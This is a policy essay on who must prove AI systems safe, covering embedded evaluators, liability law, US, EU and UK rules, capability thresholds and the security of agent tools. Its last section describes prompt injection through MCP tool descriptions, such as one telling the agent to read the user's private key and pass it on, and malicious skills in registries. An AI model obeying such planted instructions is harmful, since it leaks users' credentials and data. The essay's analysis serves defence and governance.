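
*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes an Apollo team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. If they work full-time, that is 24 person-months, six times what the review of DeepMind's case took. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines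 to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, who objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Anthropic gave wider access to one of its own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic let a Claude model read internal Slack channels, documents and code to review the company's risk report. That may be a cheap way to find mistakes, but the model is no more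 independent of Anthropic than an employee is.

An assessor's right to describe the limits of its work is valuable because readers can discount a report that leaves out what the assessor couldn't see. Describing those limits doesn't replace the missing evidence, though. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

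Assessing several companies together can reduce the dependence. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve the industry-level publication. Brundage and colleagues also propose standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They want a separate body to oversee the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

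Regulators could go further by choosing the assessors themselves and charging developers a fee, which would have to be the same whatever the assessor found. Public institutes are another option. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, so ten developers paying £6.6 million each could fund a second one. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model because there is little evidence about which works best. Still, letting developers choose and pay their own assessors looks like the weakest arrangement for any admission where a mistake would harm outsiders.

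### The burden on small entrants

A fixed cost is hardest to recover for firms with few customers. If a proof costs 10 units, a developer with 1,000 customers can recover it by charging each 0.01. A newcomer with 20 customers would have to charge each 0.5, which is as much as a customer would spend on testing the model itself.

Large developers may welcome strict rules that keep rivals out. But exempting small firms would be a mistake, because they can release dangerous models too. Varying the required proof with the possible harm makes more sense. A small firm that builds on a large developer's model could also reuse that developer's component safety case, if one existed.

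A partial subsidy can help when the proof is worth more to society than to the developer. In the earlier example, a test that cost 0.45 had a net value of 0.28 to everyone combined, but a developer who stood to gain only 0.4 wouldn't pay for it. A public body could offer the test for 0.2 and cover the other 0.25. As with the penalty default, that price would still keep out developers who know their components are harmful, whereas a free test would attract them too.

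Subsidies don't help if there are too few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on assessing frontier AI from outside the companies. Apollo then had about 15 to 20 staff, so a six-person team would have taken up roughly a third of them. Short-staffed assessors choose the models that seem riskiest or that they can learn the most from. If the law required their approval for every model, a small developer with an unremarkable model could wait a long time, which may be as bad as a refusal for a young company.

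### Proof after harm

Making someone pay after harm, instead of requiring proof beforehand, avoids the cost of proof for components that never hurt anyone. However, injured people then have to prove claims about a system whose inner workings they have never seen.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for an injured person to prove that a product was defective. Suppose a patient says that faulty software in a drug pump gave her an overdose. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the pump was defective. It must also presume a defect if she shows that the pump didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary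 use.

The claimant may still be unable to prove her case because the technology is so complex. If proving it is excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it likely caused her injury, and the court must presume whichever point she has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

A duty to disclose might lead developers to write less in their safety cases, because an honest safety case lists the defeaters the developer knew about, and the patient's lawyer would want that list. Kierans and colleagues argue instead that thorough documentation reduces a careful company's liability. That is plausible where the court asks whether the company was careless, but under the directive the court doesn't have to consider carelessness. If the law required developers to keep these records before admission, they couldn't avoid disclosure by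 keeping none.

Companies also use contracts to pass liability to their customers. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concludes that powerful developers have "far too much freedom" to do this. Firms that deploy AI often have fewer resources and are not best placed to spot the risks. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever can best prevent the harm, which is close to Calabresi's principle. Responsibility shouldn't always fall on the developer, since the hospital would still be the right party to limit the dose.

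Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can't use such a contract to escape an injured person's claim, and the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product. But businesses can still agree among themselves who finally bears the cost, and a small integrator may have little choice about the terms.

The directive is also a poor fit for harm during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, because it covers products on the market and compensates people, not companies. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that several members of the European Parliament see a gap here, because neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments go wrong.

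California sued OpenAI over the same break-in on 16 November, the day the company announced its embedded assessors. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the court reasoned as in the tugboat case, it might weigh the extra computing needed for the missing monitoring, roughly a fifth more, against the damage that monitoring could have prevented.

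Liability works less well as the possible loss grows, because a company can't pay more than it has. The component with a 2% chance of causing a loss of 99 has an expected loss of 1.98, so a repair that costs 1.5 and removes the danger is worth making. But if the developer would be bankrupt after paying 50, its own expected loss is only 1.00, and it does better by skipping the repair. Insurance helps only up to the limit of the policy. American law caps liability for a nuclear accident at the insurance available to the industry, and Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap doesn't limit the harm itself. Reactor operators in the US also need a licence before they start, so the country doesn't rely on liability alone.

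## Deploying a model: what laws and company policies require to be shown

A developer does not formally need anyone's permission to release a new frontier model in the US, the EU or Britain, but it may first have to publish a report, give a government early access, or satisfy its own policy. The table compares the rules in force, the main American proposals and one company's policy on the same four questions.

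| Regime | Who must show what | To whom | To what standard | If nobody shows anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developer: how it manages catastrophic risk | The public | Truthful, and consistent with its own framework | Model comes in; the state can seek a fine |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developer: why the remaining risk is acceptable | The European Commission | The developer's own criteria, open to later challenge | Model comes in; the Commission can fine the developer or order a withdrawal |
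| US federal practice in 2026 | Developer: the model itself, up to 30 days early | Federal agencies | Unpublished | Comes in on paper; the government may stop it |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Developer: that the model deserves approval | A new federal regulator | Whatever the regulator requires for approval | Stays out |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developer, with government testers: that the model meets safety standards | The same department | Standards set by government | Stays out until it meets them |
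| Revised FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer: its risk management, checked by outsiders | The same department | No binding federal safety standard | Comes in unless the government blocks it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Government: that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | A federal court | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage | Comes in |
| United Kingdom | Nobody, though some developers volunteer for tests | A public institute | None | Comes in |
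| OpenAI's own policy | Staff: that safeguards are enough, once a model is dangerous | OpenAI's leaders | Risk "sufficiently minimized" | Stays out |

Only three of the nine regimes prevent a model from being deployed when nobody produces evidence. Two are proposals that Congress hasn't passed, and the third is a promise that OpenAI can change.

### Disclosure without approval

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and any involvement by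 outside evaluators.

The law therefore creates a burden of production without a burden of persuasion. A developer probably complies if it truthfully reports that its model could help amateurs attack a power grid, and adds that it followed its framework and considers the risk acceptable. If it publishes nothing, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue, but the model stays on the market.

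Ziosi and colleagues (*Trust but Verify*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) defend this approach as a response to an evidence dilemma. Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but they leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need. Companies design the precautions and disclose their reasons, and public bodies can check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues also think California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, and until it does, the state will mostly have to trust the companies.

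The definitions in such a law also determine what a developer has to disclose. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with a federal draft from June. The state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths or damage would come from a single incident, but the federal draft had no such condition. If a model could help criminals carry out 200 separate cyberattacks costing $10 million each, the $2 billion total would pass the usual $1 billion threshold under the federal draft but not under the state laws, which would consider each attack separately.

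The EU's AI Act requires more. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them and reduce the risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to do so. A developer that signs the code agrees to send a report to the European Commission's AI Office before putting a model on the market. In the report, the developer must justify accepting the remaining risks and identify foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

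Such a report comes close to a safety case, but the AI Office doesn't have to accept it before the model goes on sale. The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. After release, much of the burden of persuasion moves to the Commission, which can require new safeguards if its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover (€600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion) or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is much more than in California. Fines this large give developers a strong reason to file a report, but not necessarily a good one, as the chemical dossiers under REACH showed.

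Developers can meet both laws with much the same paperwork. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both catastrophic risks under the California law and systemic risks under the EU Act. It applies to models OpenAI has released and to some that only its staff use, where those models might get around human oversight. Using one framework for both laws saves effort, but any weakness in it then affects the company's compliance with both.

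### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

US federal practice is the hardest to summarise because the government's behaviour differs from its written rule. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that it told the Treasury and two security agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The agencies also had to develop a classified test of hacking ability to help determine which models the framework would cover. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

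Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, but it ended public access altogether. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had requested the limit. The administration cleared a broad launch 12 days later. By early August it had reportedly finished the voluntary framework, which it declined to publish.

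Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that several steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), on the legal site Lawfare, also makes this case and notes that Anthropic got its models back on 1 July. A company that watched a rival lose its best products for 19 days is unlikely to treat the next request as optional. Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, had already described the order as setting up involuntary preapproval.

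The government can use export controls to get most of the effect of a licence without issuing one. Export controls have a basis in statute, and a developer that wanted to challenge them would have to sue and go without sales while it waited for a ruling. A formal licensing scheme faces the legal objection that the president can't create one by himself. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that a permitting scheme without a plausible basis in statute would quickly fail in court, which may be right.

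Conner's description seems broadly correct for the most capable models, though it rests on two episodes. In one of them, the government acted only after release, which is closer to a recall than to a licence. It is still unclear what would happen to a capable model if its developer declined to take part.

The larger problem is that the government keeps its standard secret. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. California's Proposition 65 got businesses to produce information because they could find out what limit they had to meet. A developer that doesn't know what would satisfy the government can't design a test to show that its model qualifies, so the threat of refusal makes the developer cautious without making it better informed. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model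 release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the campaign group Protect Democracy is suing to obtain information about the framework.

Keeping the tests secret can be reasonable, since developers could train their models to pass published ones and attackers might learn from them. These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework, including the criteria for failing, which can be published without revealing the tests.

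The administration has since added an industry agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president presented it on 29 September as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them. On 3 December the task force in charge set its first deadlines. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists January dates for control standards and board reviews. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a report that describes the agreement as nonbinding, so an auditor who found a dangerous model could tell the company but couldn't keep the model off the market.

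### What the bills in Congress would change

In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to have the government, rather than companies, set binding safety standards. Their letter was published by ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation. By early December, Congress had three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in where they place the burden of proof.

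The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, is the clearest case of default-deny. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would check it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. It would still be a real change, because a statutory licence needs a legal basis that a developer can read and argue about.

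The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the public or even the company's own staff used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes the draft's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, who wants companies to be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide use, a plain statement of affirmative safety. Testing before internal use also makes sense after the Hugging Face break-in.

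The drawback is that most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, although the Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.

The FRONTIER Act leaves more of the burden on the government. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, called that version "a visibility bill at heart", though it noted that the bill included an emergency power. The revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards. Developers would have to produce evidence, but officials would have to make the case for stopping a model.

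Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, goes furthest in that direction. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

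The department would then have to persuade a federal court. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would hurt the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In the threshold formula, the court would weigh B explicitly, while L would matter mainly as a pass-or-fail test, in which a model that might kill 60,000 people would get the same result as one that might kill 60.

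Evaluators might think a model has a 10% chance of being able to help criminals shut down hospital networks across a country, but be unable to settle the question with the tests they have. MONITOR requires the developer to convince the regulator, so the model probably wouldn't be deployed. It probably would be under Anthropic's draft, because the department has to convince a judge that the risk is imminent. Imminence may be the hardest part to prove, since criminals might need months to learn what the model can do.

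Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests won out over its safety concerns. He also sees the draft as the work of a company that a capricious government had targeted, and that experience is the best argument for the draft. In June, Anthropic lost two products without the government first having to persuade a court. Requiring the government to show evidence to a judge would protect a developer that was really being punished for annoying the president. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

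But there are other ways to restrain officials besides making them go to court first. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Suppose a release produces 1 unit of benefit a year and a disaster would do 99 units of harm. A two-week block while a judge examines the evidence would forgo about 0.04 units of benefit, so it would be worthwhile if the chance of a disaster in those two weeks were above roughly 0.04%. A short block with a quick hearing therefore makes more sense than requiring full proof before the government can act, provided officials can't keep renewing the block.

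Anthropic's draft also lets evaluators certify themselves and accept payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete on leniency and price, and the Gujarat experiment gives some reason to share his worry. The draft doesn't let the department set standards for evaluators, so officials would need a new law to fix the problem.

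A testing deadline can make release the default without anyone noticing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan that makes testing by a federal centre compulsory before release. The centre couldn't block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If the centre had staff to test eight models a quarter and developers submitted 12, four would be released untested. If release required approval, those four would have to wait, perhaps for months, which is hard on a small company with a harmless product. A sensible compromise would allow release after a missed deadline only for models that an initial screen had found to be well short of dangerous abilities.

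Britain is not yet choosing between such rules. A House of Commons committee opened an inquiry in October by hearing former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left. According to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said officials had admitted that the government still hadn't decided how or when it would act. The committee's November report, *Guardrails for growth*, lists missing safety evidence before release as one of ten gaps. This gap may be among the easier ones to narrow, because developers that have signed the EU code already write a report on each new model, and Britain could require a copy. The government would then need people able to judge what the report shows.

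### Capability thresholds and the decision on Astra

Company policies mostly rely on capability thresholds. A developer tests what a model could do without safeguards, and if the model crosses a threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards are adequate. This spares developers of harmless models most of the work of proof, but it makes the decision about the threshold very important.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In hacking, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

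Someone also has to bear the burden of proof about whether a model has crossed the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, though it had not shown that the model could. OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 was partly a response to preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. In both cases doubt was enough to trigger the duty, which is right when L is far larger than B.

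OpenAI later rated both GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and GPT-6.2 Astra is now on public sale. This is consistent with the policy, which allows a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI can no longer rely on an inability argument. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute found that both models had broken through its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

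The institute ran these tests with the safeguards switched off, so its results confirm how much depends on the safeguards but don't measure how well they work. If it is safe to give ordinary customers access to Astra, that is because OpenAI can recognise and refuse dangerous requests, keep determined users from getting around the refusals, and catch those who succeed. The public most needs evidence that OpenAI can do these things.

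The results also show how quickly such evidence goes out of date. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. Models went from beating that network to beating the hardest one in less than eight months, so more than two advances of that size could occur during the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. This is weaker than OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs, which let any one of several senior leaders veto a run. The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This clause means that the least careful developer could lower the standard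 of proof for everyone else, though OpenAI might argue that one careful company can't reduce a risk that another has already created.

OpenAI is not unusual in leaving the standard open with "sufficiently minimized." The twelve company frameworks scored between 8% and 35% on Stelling and colleagues' 65 criteria. A company that copied the best practices from all twelve would still have scored only 52%. The frameworks rarely show that the measures they list would be sufficient. A typical one might commit the developer to monitoring and filters above a certain threshold without explaining why those would reduce the risk enough, or how much risk would remain.

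The content of developers' own frameworks matters more now that laws rely on them. SB 53 makes a large developer follow its own framework, and the EU code makes it apply its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a developer that promises little has little to prove. A law could fix this without setting a single national standard by requiring each framework to state a limit on risk and give evidence that the safeguards meet it. Regulators could then compare companies and ask the laxest to explain itself.

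### A limit for every laboratory

If each developer sets its own threshold, a cautious developer risks falling behind. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Hashim and colleagues describe the proposal, which The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, as a call for standards that would keep people "in control of the future". A developer would have to show adequate safeguards to pass each limit, and the limits would move over time.

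This is default-deny with a trigger that everyone shares, and it would remove much of the penalty for being careful. It needs a measure of ability that all laboratories can apply. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability p_i at each of N places in a text, then

perplexity = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

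A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing at random among 20 equally likely words. If the probability is 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a shared limit would set a minimum perplexity, and a laboratory would have to show its safeguards to go below it.

Perplexity is simple to measure and doesn't require agreement on a list of dangerous tasks. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects it to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. A developer could make a model much better at hacking by rewarding successful attacks, without much changing how well it predicts ordinary text. Kaplan published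 Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea.

His objections to using perplexity alone seem strong. Regulators already accept crude triggers such as tonnage, but a chemical company can't easily make a more dangerous substance while producing less of it, whereas an AI developer has an obvious way around a perplexity threshold. Perplexity would work better alongside direct tests of dangerous abilities, with the duty applying if a model crossed either threshold.

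The proposal also leaves open who would decide whether safeguards were adequate. If the laboratories judged one another, each might hesitate to refuse a rival whose vote it would need later. The SAFE AI Act would give that decision to a public body, the government's AI testing centre, which could require companies to set limits on how fast capabilities grow and to keep a stated level of human oversight.

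### Restricted access

A developer can admit a model for some users only, rather than releasing it to everyone or withholding it entirely. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability it judged too dangerous for general release. Its programme, Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software.

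Restricting access is attractive because it can remove most of the loss and keep a useful part of the benefit. The earlier component, with p = 2%, B = 1 and L = 99, is worth −1.00 if everyone gets it. If a group of vetted defenders gets 30% of the benefit and exposes the world to 3% of the loss, restricted access is worth 0.29 − 0.06, or about 0.23. Refusing to release it is worth 0, so restricted release is the best of the three options.

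Restricting a model to vetted users also moves part of the burden of proof to them. Each user has to show that they can be trusted with the model, so the developer doesn't have to show that it is safe for anyone to use. A bank or the maintainer of a widely used operating system can prove this fairly easily, but an independent security researcher in a poor country may have the same skill and honest intentions and no way to prove them.

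*Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies this idea to AI hacking tools by proposing three levels of access. Developers would promote wide access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones, and "Deny by Default" for the most dangerous. Even at the most restrictive level, the proposal gives priority to defenders, because attackers will eventually get similar tools and defenders need time to prepare. The default would therefore differ between users, which a rule about the model as a whole can't achieve.

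How much time defenders gain depends on how soon other developers catch up. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June and found its ability to exploit flaws about seven months ahead of trend. If that is right, the restriction gave defenders about seven months, or less if someone stole the model. That isn't long for a hospital that takes a year to replace old software.

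A developer can also restrict what users do with a model rather than who may use it. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public while keeping Mythos 5, the same underlying model, for a narrower group. Fable 5 had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The case for release was a control argument that depended on the safeguards recognising dangerous requests. The government imposed its export controls three days later. Anthropic had been satisfied with its own evidence, but the government evidently was not, and there was no published standard an outsider could use to judge who was right.

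Whoever chooses the trusted users gains power. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, it shared their names with the government. Conner warns that an administration could in principle secretly give one political party early access to the best models before an election and deny it to the other. A company could likewise favour customers who don't compete with it. Published criteria, a right to appeal and an expiry date that can be extended only with a new justification would limit such abuse. The expiry date matters because a restriction that made sense at first protects very little once several rivals sell the same ability, and by then its main effect may be to keep smaller defenders from using it.

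## Admitting tools and plug-ins for AI agents

Senior managers and sometimes a government help decide whether to release a frontier model, but often one employee who wants to finish some work decides whether to connect a tool to a model. That tool may still gain access to the employee's email, files and passwords.

### How an agent gains a tool

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to other systems. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, explains that Anthropic introduced it in 2024. Without tools, a model can only list steps for a person to carry out. A program called a server offers the tools, which might search a database or send email. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, describes the exchange:

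1. The application that runs the model asks the server which tools it has.
2. The server sends each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs.
3. The model reads the descriptions, chooses a tool and fills in the inputs.
4. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which the model also reads.

The model reads two texts that the tool's author controls, the tool's description and its result, and either can contain hidden instructions. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (2026) gives the example of a description containing an instruction to read the user's private key and pass it to the tool.

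A skill is a folder of written instructions for the agent, often with scripts for it to run. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, studied 98,380 skills and found that an installed skill typically runs on the user's computer with all the user's privileges. They confirmed 157 as malicious. About 84% of the harmful features in those skills were in the written instructions, and less than 9% were in executable code.

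The MCP specification is close to default-deny for tools without labels. An application should presume that such a tool can change things, destroy data and contact the outside world. The author can rebut this by labelling the tool "read-only", but the label is only the author's claim, and applications must not trust it unless they otherwise trust the server. According to a post by Model Context Protocol (2026), most applications trust a tool because someone installed it, which amounts to default-allow in practice.

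Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the protocol's July 2026 revision shifts even more of the work of enforcing security to the developers and companies that use it.

### Registries and who checks them

People find tools through public registries. The official MCP Registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, requires publishers to prove that they control the name they publish under, for example through a GitHub account or a web domain. Publishers supply the rest of the information themselves. The registry's *Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware and spam but not servers with security vulnerabilities. They remove a server by marking its entry as deleted, and other lists may then drop it.

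The registry leaves stricter rules to others. When the registry launched, Model Context Protocol (2025) expected marketplaces to build public lists with their own criteria and companies to build private lists.

| Arrangement | Who must show what | How quickly a bad tool is found |
|---|---|---|
| Open registry | Publisher: control of a name. Critic: that the tool is malicious | After someone examines it and reports it |
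| Curated list | Publisher: that the tool satisfies a reviewer | At review, or after a report |
| Signed packages | Publisher: that the files are its own and unaltered | Tampering at once, a dishonest publisher only after a report |
| Organisation's allowlist | Employee or vendor: that the tool is safe enough for this organisation | At review, or when a later check finds a change |

An organisation-wide allowlist lets one review cover many people. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes a system in which an administrator authorises a connection once and employees then get it automatically. A mistake by the administrator therefore affects all of those employees.

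Small firms often can't afford much review. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened its add-on marketplace to small teams in February and began scanning add-ons for malware in August, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which has a minimum of 20 seats. Anthropic tells everyone else to read the code themselves, which leaves the work to the customers least able to do it. Anthropic looks like the cheapest cost avoider because it could scan each public add-on once for everyone.

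### Malicious tools found so far

The first known malicious MCP server was postmark-mcp, a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. It let agents send email through the Postmark service, and its developer had copied it from Postmark's own tool of the same name. Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, found that 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer.

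OSV's public malware database listed the package on 26 September, nine days after the bad version appeared (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). Paubox reports 1,643 downloads. The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed could go on forwarding their users' email.

Koi describes a tool that earned people's trust before it became malicious. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, only two days before the malicious version. If that date is right, users had almost no track record to rely on, although the 15 version numbers made it look as if they did.

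ClawHub, a marketplace of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw, had a much larger problem. According to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there. Secure Blink dates the first malicious uploads to 27 January 2026. On 1 and 2 February, Koi audited all 2,857 skills on the site and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. All but six seemed to come from one campaign. OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills only after the audit. By 5 February, researchers had linked 1,184 malicious packages to just 12 accounts.

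Scanning has not kept malicious skills out of registries. *MalSkills* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) searched 150,108 skills from seven registries and confirmed 400 as malicious. Of these, 262 were in three registries, including ClawHub, that already had security checks. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported another large group in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*.

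Some attackers now put malware in versions of tools people already want. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied existing skills and added code to steal passwords later. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, although not every download necessarily produced a victim. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) covers a campaign that has offered "improved" versions of popular coding skills since July. The original account is gone, but on 26 November the security company AIR still counted 487 public repositories containing the malware.

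| Case | First malicious upload to exposure | What was left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | 9 days | Installed copies |
| ClawHub campaign | About 5 days | Many packages still live |
| "Improved" coding skills | About 4 months | 487 repositories |

Registries act when someone gives them proof. They removed all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported. Finding the bad tools is the slow part, and an open registry leaves that to volunteers, researchers and security companies with products to sell.

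### What the evidence for a tool shows

A publisher's identity is useful mainly against impersonators. The developer of postmark-mcp used his real name, so knowing it would not have protected anyone, but checking whether Postmark had published the package would have. Similarly, a digital signature is evidence only about the file that was signed. In the campaign of "improved" skills, the attacker included a genuine, validly signed updater from the text editor Notepad++, which loaded a malicious file from the same folder.

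Code review works well for a small tool that runs on the user's computer, and a careful reader could have spotted the extra line in postmark-mcp. It works less well for a tool on someone else's server. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article by a researcher at OX Security, warns that such a server can run entirely different code from what its owner has published.

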